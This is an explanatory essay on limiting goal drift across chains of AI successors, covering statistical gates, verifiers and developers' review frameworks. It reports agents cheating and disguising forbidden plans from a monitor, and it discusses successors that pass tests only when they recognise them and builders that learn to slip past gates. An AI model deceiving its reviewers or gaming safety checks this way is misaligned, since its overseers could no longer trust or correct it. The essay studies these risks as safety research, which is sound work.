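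A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods in the final results came from a cheating attempt. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it could easily have had the same blind spots as the agents.

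### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a builder trains n successors independently, and a perfectly reliable check finds no drift in any of them. If the chance of drift is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n, or roughly exp(−pn). The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Since ln 20 is almost exactly 3, this gives

p ≈ 3/n

If none of n tested successors has drifted, the 95% upper bound on the chance of drift is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer therefore needs about 300 clean successors to say with 95% confidence that the chance of drift is below 1%. Laplace's rule would estimate the chance at 0.33% from the same result, but that is an average over possible values, not an upper bound. If one of the n successors has drifted, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

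Halving the chance of drift therefore doubles the number of trials needed to confirm the lower chance. The table shows how many clean trials are needed at each handoff if the allowed chance starts at 1%.

| Handoff | Geometric, r = 0.5 | Geometric, r = 0.9 | 1/n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 154,000 | 774 | 30,000 |
| 20 | 157 million | 2,200 | 120,000 |
| 50 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 52,000 | 750,000 |
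| 100 | 1.9 × 10^32 | 10 million | 3 million |

Under any geometric schedule, the number of trials needed to verify each handoff grows exponentially along the chain. An equal split is easier to verify but still takes many trials. If N handoffs share a total risk of R, each may carry a risk of about R/N, which takes 3N/R trials to confirm, or 3N²/R for the whole chain. For a total risk of 10%, a chain of six handoffs needs 180 trials per handoff, and a chain of 500 needs 15,000 per handoff.

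Each trial requires training a complete successor, so 180 trials would mean training 180 frontier models, which no developer could afford. Small updates are much cheaper to repeat, but a chain contains more of them, so each must be held to a lower risk. With a billion code changes and a 10% budget for total risk, verifying each change would take 30 billion clean trials.

A developer could reduce the number of trials needed by testing several safeguards separately. Suppose each of three safeguards catches all of 300 drifted models, which suggests that it misses at most 1% of drifted models. If all three bounds hold and the safeguards fail independently, a drifted model gets past all of them at most once in a million times. Confirming that figure directly would take three million trials instead of 900. But if one drifted model in 10,000 can evade all three safeguards for the same reason, the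 true figure is at least 100 times higher, and the 900 trials have only about a 9% chance of including such a model. Separate testing needs fewer trials because it assumes independence, which is much harder to test than the individual safeguards.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are like the real handoff. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, suggested that Yudkowsky didn't trust any statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted such guarantees "to do what the guarantee actually says." If 1,000 draws from a barrel were independent and came from the same distribution, he would accept that the next one had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure. (By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is three in a thousand.) But 10,000 trials in simulation and a later one in the real world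 don't come from the same distribution.

Yudkowsky's example was an AI that makes people happy because its goal is to make them smile. It passes every test as long as making people happy is its only way to produce smiles. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it stops making people happy. Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, objected that an AI with such a crude understanding of the world wouldn't get far. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal. Steinhardt thought that any capable system would already have to cope with constant change. That is a good reason to expect the system's abilities to be robust, but weaker evidence that its goals would be.

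A small difference between tests and reality can make further testing almost useless. If the tests never include a kind of handoff that makes up 0.1% of real ones, they can't rule out drift in every handoff of that kind. After a million trials without drift, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0003%, but the true chance could still be 0.1%.

### A failure chance of 10^−100

The 2013 announcement argued that statistical testing is unsuitable for self-modifications that could cause a catastrophe. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter objected that many statistical methods give results that are essentially proofs, such as showing that the probability that a failure exists is at most 10^−100. Yudkowsky asked how any test could show this for a generic problem without about 10^100 trials. He added that even with that many trials, the guarantee would be only as strong as the belief that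 the test cases came from exactly the same distribution as real ones, "down to the 100th decimal place."

He allowed for an exception if the problem has a suitable structure. If each test has an independent 50% chance of revealing that something lacks a desired property, then something without that property has less than a 10^−100 chance of passing 333 tests. Computer scientists can test whether huge numbers are prime in a similar way, because any composite number fails each randomized test with at least a known probability.

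The commenter replied that it depends on what one wants to guarantee. Far fewer than 10^100 independent samples are enough to show that two averages differ by at most 0.01, with a chance of error below 10^−100. Hoeffding's inequality confirms this kind of claim. About 1.2 million samples are enough to estimate the average of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 with that chance of error, and four times as many reduce the chance of error to 10^−400. The commenter added that if a problem has no structure at all, nobody could prove anything about it either.

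Both sides had a point, because they were talking about different probabilities. In the commenter's example, 10^−100 is the chance that the samples are misleading. The samples could show with near certainty that a method's failure rate is below 1%, which is still far too high for a billion modifications. Yudkowsky wanted the failure rate itself to be as low as 10^−100. The number of samples needed grows only logarithmically as the allowed chance of misleading samples shrinks, but confirming a low failure rate takes many samples unless there is some structure to exploit.

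The ideal test for goal drift would give any drifted successor at least a 50% chance of failing, however often it had passed before. Present tests don't do this. A model that recognizes one test and behaves well in it will probably recognize many of the others, so 333 passes could provide little more evidence than one.

Yudkowsky said he would accept a failure chance of 10^−100 from any source whose assumptions were true. He said he could see how to get one for a computer chip, by starting with transistors that rarely fail and proving that the whole program still works if any single instruction goes wrong. Another commenter noted that even a theorem prover running on real hardware fails far more often than once in 10^100 times. But keeping the total risk to 1% over Yudkowsky's billion modifications would only require a chance of 10^−11 at each.

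In a related exchange, Steinhardt suggested a different way to get a lasting guarantee without proofs. Let X be a measure of a system's quality between 0 and 1, where 0 means permanent catastrophe. X may rise or fall at each step, but suppose its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never below its current value. (Mathematicians call this a submartingale.) The expected value of X after any number of steps is then at least its starting value, X_0. Since X is never more than 1, its expected value can't exceed the chance that it is still above zero. So

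chance of no catastrophe ≥ X_0

If X starts at 0.95, the chance of catastrophe is at most 5% no matter how long the chain gets, even though every step is uncertain. Steinhardt imagined a rule that would let an AI take a risk only if it expected to learn enough to reduce future risks by at least as much.

Another participant objected that this mostly restates the problem without showing how to make the condition hold. A developer would need a measure of quality that reaches zero only in a catastrophe, and a way to know that the next step won't lower it on average. Statistical tests could show this only if they remained valid as the system changed.

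## Can a gate on each successor keep the total risk within a budget?

A gate is a check that accepts or rejects each proposed successor. With a good enough gate, a developer wouldn't need every builder to be reliable, because the total risk would depend only on the bad successors the gate accepted. A gate that rejected everything would meet any risk budget, so a useful gate must also accept enough good successors for progress to continue.

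### Statistical Gödel Machines

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after it finds a formal proof that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for complex learning systems. In October 2025 Wu and colleagues proposed replacing the proof with a statistical test, and they have since revised their design. Each attempt to change the system has five steps.

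1. The system proposes changes and may screen them cheaply on development data.
2. It selects one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the score for comparing the two and the rules of the test.
3. Before anyone sees a test result, the gate reserves a share of the error budget for this attempt. Call the share for attempt k a_k.
4. The gate compares the two versions on fresh data. It installs the candidate if the evidence is strong enough for the reserved share, and otherwise keeps the current version.
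5. The gate records the outcome. A failed attempt still uses up its share, so the system gets no free retries.

The share a_k is the largest chance the test may have of accepting a candidate that isn't better. If all the shares add up to at most d, the chance of ever accepting such a candidate is at most d, however many attempts the system makes.

The proof takes two lines. Whatever happened in earlier attempts, the chance that candidate k is no better and the gate still accepts it is at most a_k. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances (the union bound), so

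chance of any false acceptance ≤ a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + … ≤ d

The same inequality keeps the total risk of drift below the sum of the drift probabilities.

With a budget of d = 5%, the schedule d/(k(k+1)) gives the first three attempts 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%. The schedule 6d/(π²k²) gives them 3.0%, 0.76% and 0.34%. Both can continue forever without exceeding the budget. A developer who knows that there will be K attempts can give each one d/K.

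### The cost of evidence

Smaller shares require stronger evidence, but the number of comparisons needed rises slowly. One of the tests starts with an imaginary dollar and bets part of the money on the candidate in each comparison. If the candidate isn't better, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to 1/a_k dollars is at most a_k. So the gate can accept the candidate as soon as the money reaches that amount.

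Under the first schedule, the first attempt has to reach $40 and the tenth $2,200. If the candidate is better and the stakes are sensible, the money tends to grow exponentially. Reaching $2,200 then takes only about twice as many comparisons as reaching $40, because the number of comparisons grows with log(1/a_k).

Wu and colleagues also give a formula for a simpler test with a fixed number of comparisons, n. If the candidate's average score is higher by μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the test accepts it with probability at least 1 − β when n is above

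(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/a_k) + √ln(1/β))²

The table applies this to a candidate that is 5 percentage points better, with a 90% chance of acceptance and a total error budget of 5%.

| Schedule of error shares | Attempt 1 | Attempt 10 | Attempt 100 | Attempt 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d/(k(k+1)) | 9,500 | 14,700 | 20,100 | 25,200 |
| Geometric, r = 0.9 | 11,700 | 12,900 | 24,100 | 116,000 |
| Geometric, r = 0.5 | 9,500 | 17,400 | 80,300 | 623,000 |
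| Equal, for 1,000 attempts | 17,400 | 17,400 | 17,400 | 17,400 |

If a_k = d/(k(k+1)), log(1/a_k) grows roughly as 2 ln k, so each tenfold increase in the number of attempts adds about 5,000 comparisons. If a_k shrinks geometrically instead, log(1/a_k) grows in proportion to k, and the number of comparisons eventually does too.

Even the geometric schedule with r = 0.5 needs only about 47,000 comparisons at the 50th attempt. By the rule of three, confirming a drift probability that halves at every handoff would take about 10^17 trials by then. The gate needs far fewer because a_k is only the chance that the samples are misleading, not a failure rate. The size of the improvement affects the number of comparisons much more than the share does. Detecting a gain of 0.5 percentage points instead of 5 takes 100 times as many.

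### Tests of the gate

Wu and colleagues first tried their gate on a small numerical task. The system adjusted how finely it divided functions when calculating integrals, and its score was the share of 36 problems it solved accurately enough. They ran 2,000 simulations of 40 proposals under each policy.

| Policy | Runs with a false acceptance | Final share of problems solved | Comparisons per run |
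|---|---|---|---|
| Quick screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Full test with a fixed 5% error rate | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Full test with a shared 5% budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Most runs with only quick screening accepted a harmful change, though the final scores were less than two points apart. The budget had no advantage over fixed 5% tests here. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate solutions, quick screening alone led to no mistakes, so the full tests added work but no benefit.

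A second set of simulations included useful, useless and harmful proposals. False acceptances occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with a shared budget, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% with fixed 5% tests. Nearly all of this difference came from runs that had accepted useless changes but no harmful ones. The shared budget also blocked improvements. In one of the settings with smaller gains, the gate accepted 0.32 useful changes per run with the shared budget, compared with 1.30 with fixed tests.

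Part of that loss came from stakes that were too large for such small gains. At the tenth attempt, the full test had a 4.6% chance of accepting an improvement of 0.10. But even the best possible test with the same 512 observations would have had only a 14.6% chance, so a better design couldn't have recovered most of the loss.

Fixed tests did well partly because most useless proposals failed the initial screening, but these tests provide no guarantee over a whole run. If a system made 40 useless proposals and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of accepting at least one would be 87%.

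Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on a real image classifier, but with only two candidates. The first, which had trained further at a lower learning rate, was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than the current version in 25,000 comparisons, and the gate installed it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain in the full test, so the gate rejected it. A fixed 5% test would have made the same decisions, so the run shows that the procedure works in practice but not that the budget helps.

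### What a better score leaves out

How far this limits goal drift depends on the score. A 5% error budget would limit the total risk of drift to 5% if no drifted successor could ever score higher than a builder with the intended goals, because every accepted drift would then be a false acceptance. Nobody has a score that guarantees this. On a test of coding ability, a successor with different goals could actually be better at coding, so accepting it would not count as an error. On an alignment test, a drifted successor could earn a higher score by behaving well only when it recognized the test.

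A gate based on the average score can also miss rare disasters. A candidate that raises the average by 5 points but causes a catastrophe in one task out of 100,000 would probably pass. Wu and colleagues say that their result doesn't limit catastrophic losses of this kind.

The guarantee also requires a part of the system that no candidate can change, including the evaluator, the test data, the test itself and the record of how much budget remains. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) follows the same principle for an agent that edits its own harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a language model. The paper warns that such an agent might remove safety restrictions or find the answers to its tests, so its designers put every safeguard outside the harness.

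Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, goes further and freezes the underlying model. Only a small adapter and the harness can change, and each change has to pass a gate with a fixed error budget. On 52 software problems, the full design raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Freezing the model limits what can go wrong, but it also means the gate can only choose among behaviors the model already has. A chain of successors with new weights wouldn't have this protection. Wu and colleagues also say that Sengupta doesn't prove that the complete design is safe.

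A verifier that never changes could become outdated, though. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) lets a system edit its own evaluator, but only when the evaluator's results diverge from those of a real-world evaluator. This could fix a bad evaluator, but an error budget for the old evaluator doesn't cover the new one. Replacing the verifier is in effect another handoff and needs its own justification.

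### Bio-creep in medical software

Statisticians had already studied a similar problem in medicine. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update medical AI under rules agreed in advance, without a new review each time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined what could happen if such rules allowed each new version to be slightly worse than the last. The losses could add up, a problem that statisticians call bio-creep in drug trials.

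In one simulation, a gate allowed an update to be up to 5 percentage points worse on one measure of accuracy if it was better on another. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. When the gate compared each proposal only with the latest approved version, it approved about nine updates on average. The share of ill patients that the software detected fell from 79% to 72%, and so did the share of healthy people it correctly cleared.

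When the gate compared each proposal with every version approved so far, both measures stayed near 78%. Unless a test gives a wrong result, this comparison ensures that the latest version is at most 5 points worse than the best earlier one. Comparing only with the original version worked less well in a simulation where the software first improved and then alternately got worse and better, because later versions could lose much of the progress and still beat the original.

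Wu and colleagues avoid bio-creep on their chosen score by requiring every candidate to be strictly better. But a developer usually wants a successor to be more capable and no less safe, and in practice "no less safe" means within some margin. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests. If the margin allowed a safety score to fall by 1 point at each of 13 handoffs, the total loss could reach 13 points.

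Feng and colleagues also describe "alpha-death", in which a gate with a permanent error budget uses up so much of it that it can hardly approve anything. To avoid this, they limit the expected number of bad approvals only within a moving window, so that old tests stop counting. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 per window of length 15. Over 200 rounds, that allows about 2.5 bad approvals in total, so it wouldn't protect against an error that only has to happen once. They suggest that experts could instead do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

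Their guarantees also require the patient data to come from the same distribution throughout, as a follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out. AI successors would be harder to handle, because their abilities change the situations they face.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for a gate that weighs gains on tasks an agent used to fail against losses on tasks it used to do well. If the chances of error allowed for each decision sum to no more than a budget for the whole run, the total gain is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed for each accepted change, except with a probability no greater than that budget. But the gate can stop approving changes before the agent is perfect.

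For example, suppose the gate allows an average change of 5 percentage points on tasks that used to go well, and measurement errors add up to 2 points. To be safe, the gate counts the whole allowance as a possible loss. If the agent fails 10% of its tasks, a candidate must gain more than 6.5 points from those tasks, where up to 10 are available. If the agent fails only 5%, a candidate must gain more than 6.75 points, but at most 5 are available, so nothing can pass. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses can raise the success rate beyond which no candidate can pass.

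### Must a strict gate stop accepting good changes?

Wu and colleagues prove that their kind of gate eventually stops accepting changes if the error shares have a finite sum and there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence in any one test can favor a candidate. But for the simulations with 512 observations, the resulting bound on the average number of acceptances is 2^512 times the error budget, which is far too large to be useful.

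Scrivens builds a theory around this conflict. Let f_n be the chance that the gate accepts the nth proposal if the proposal is unsafe, and t_n the chance if it is safe. Scrivens wants the f_n to have a finite sum, which gives a positive chance of never accepting an unsafe change, and the t_n to have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops.

The two aims conflict when safe and unsafe changes can look alike. For any reading that the gate might get, let L be how many times likelier that reading is from a safe change than from an unsafe one. If L were never more than 10, the gate could accept safe changes at most 10 times as often as unsafe ones. In general L has no maximum, but a standard result called Hölder's inequality still gives

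t_n ≤ C × f_n^β

where β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on how much the safe and unsafe changes overlap.

Suppose the readings follow two bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart. One version of the bound is then t_n ≤ 2.72 × f_n^(2/3). If f_n is 6.1%/n², which adds up to 10%, then t_n is at most 0.42/n^(4/3). These limits add up to about 1.5 over an endless chain, so the gate would accept fewer than two proposals on average even if every one were safe.

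Scrivens proves that this happens for any schedule that falls at least as fast as 1/n^p, with p above 1, if the overlap is large enough in a technical sense. This includes every geometric schedule. A schedule that falls more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), can avoid this. With bell curves, the best gate's t_n exceeds f_n by a factor that grows faster than any power of ln n, which is enough to make the sum of the t_n infinite while the sum of the f_n stays finite.

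### How many acceptances are enough?

For a chain of known length, Scrivens calculates the most acceptances that a gate can achieve. Let B be the sum of the false acceptance rates over N proposals, and let the separation be the distance between the averages of the two bell curves, in standard deviations. An equal split of B is best, and if all the proposals are safe, the average number of acceptances is at most

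N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + separation)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Given one safe and one unsafe change, a gate with a separation of 1 could identify the unsafe one 76% of the time, rising to 98% with a separation of 3.

| Proposals, N | Sum of false acceptance rates, B | Separation 1 | Separation 2 | Separation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 27 |
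| 500 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 31 | 147 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 13 | 690 | 13,900 |
| 1 million | 1 | 87 | 2,950 | 39,800 |

Scrivens emphasizes that 87 out of a million proposals are accepted, compared with 500,000 for a gate that can prove half of them safe. For a short chain, the separation matters more than the number of proposals. Scrivens concedes that an ordinary classifier may be good enough for up to about 100 steps if the budget is generous.

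B can often be larger than the risk budget, because the false acceptance rate f_n applies only to unsafe proposals. If 1% of proposals are unsafe, a false acceptance rate of 20% adds a risk of 0.2% per proposal. A 10% risk budget over 50 proposals then allows B = 10 instead of 0.1. With a separation of 1, the maximum number of acceptances rises from 1.5 to about 28.

A builder could also keep proposing successors until one passes. The gate then divides the odds that an accepted successor is unsafe by t/f, the ratio of the two acceptance rates. If 1% of proposals are unsafe, keeping the total risk to 10% over 50 completed handoffs requires a ratio of about 4.8. A gate with a separation of 1 can reach that ratio while accepting 29% of safe proposals. For 500 handoffs, the ratio must be about 48, and the same gate could accept only about one safe proposal in 1,100. A gate with a separation of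 3 could reach the higher ratio while accepting 81% of safe proposals.

This assumes that the share of unsafe proposals stays at 1% and that safe and unsafe proposals remain just as easy to tell apart. If the builder learned from each rejection how to get past the gate, unsafe proposals could become harder to distinguish from safe ones.

But a gate can increase the separation by collecting more evidence, as Wu and colleagues' gate does. To accept half of all safe changes, a gate needs a separation of 2.9 if f is one in 500, and 4.8 if f is one in a million. When observations are independent, the separation grows with the square root of their number, so the stricter gate needs only about 2.7 times as many observations. If an unsafe successor recognizes the tests, though, running more tests may not increase the separation at all.

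The number of acceptances is also a poor measure of progress. Eighty-seven large improvements could matter more than 500,000 tiny ones, and a chain of whole models might need only a dozen acceptances to reach superhuman ability.

### Proving that a change is safe

Scrivens proposes using a sound verifier, which accepts a change only if it can prove the change is safe. Its false acceptance rate is zero, so the risk stays at zero however many changes it accepts.

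The simplest version starts with a system known to be safe by some margin m. If changing the weights by a distance x can change the system's behavior by at most L times x, every change smaller than m/L is safe. For example, a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles had a margin of 0.326 and an L of about 44.6, so the verifier could accept any change in the weights smaller than 0.0073. Once the changes add up to this distance, a developer can check the new system, measure its margin and start again.

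Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, compared this verifier with 18 classifiers on the same 240-weight network. All the classifiers failed the two conditions, even some that had labeled all their training examples correctly. But most ran with a roughly constant false acceptance rate, which fails in any endless chain, so these results don't really test the theorem. A gate that Scrivens retrained along the way instead rejected everything after step 42.

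The verifier accepted all 500 proposals, and none was unsafe. But these proposals were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged, and the verifier accepted none when the changes were as large as those. With repeated checks and fresh starts, it did allow the network to improve by 10.4% over ten rounds.

The theorem doesn't limit the verifier, because the verifier uses the complete weights. Any complete set of weights is either safe or unsafe, so the two kinds overlap only when a gate uses a summary, such as the 13 numbers that some of the classifiers used. The theorem doesn't limit a classifier that uses all the weights either, although training a good one may be very hard. In three other simulated robots, Scrivens measured separations of 0.06 to 0.09, at which even the best gate could correctly classify a change as safe or unsafe only 52% or 53% of the time.

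The proofs are also only as reliable as the value of L. For small networks, Scrivens could calculate a guaranteed limit on L, but in larger experiments L was an estimate. In one of five runs with a simulated robot arm and obstacles, the verifier accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks, where a sound verifier would have accepted none.

Scrivens also tried the method while fine-tuning a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The verifier approved 79% of 200 training steps without a new safety test, and the tests that were run found no violations. But each test used only ten hostile prompts. With 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests, and the final model wasn't safe by that standard.

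Applying this method to goals would require a precise definition of which goals are safe and a way to measure how far a system is from losing them. It also covers only small changes to existing weights, and a successor trained from scratch would normally be far outside the verified distance.

### How developers review their models

OpenAI's safeguards depend on the stage a model has reached. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment on release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development.

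OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star."

These rules apply to one model or training run at a time. A limit on each model bounds the total risk only if it accounts for how many models will follow.

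OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* calls for estimates of the severity and probability of harm from several risks, including loss of control. A developer could use such estimates to keep a risk budget for the whole chain, setting the total in advance and subtracting each new model's estimated risk. If the number of models is unknown, their shares could follow the d/(k(k+1)) schedule. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research would leave some time to make the estimate.

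Developers also have to count rejected versions toward the total risk. If a developer retrains a flawed model ten times, and each version has a 1% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 10%. Changing the tests between attempts makes the total harder to calculate.

This kind of estimate is a judgment, without the mathematical guarantee behind Wu and colleagues' error shares. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which such a judgment could easily have been wrong. When staff began limited use of a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. If it had estimated the model's share of a risk budget before seeing these failures, the estimate would probably have been too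 low.

Outside evaluators might catch some of these errors. OpenAI, whose models are building their successors, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.
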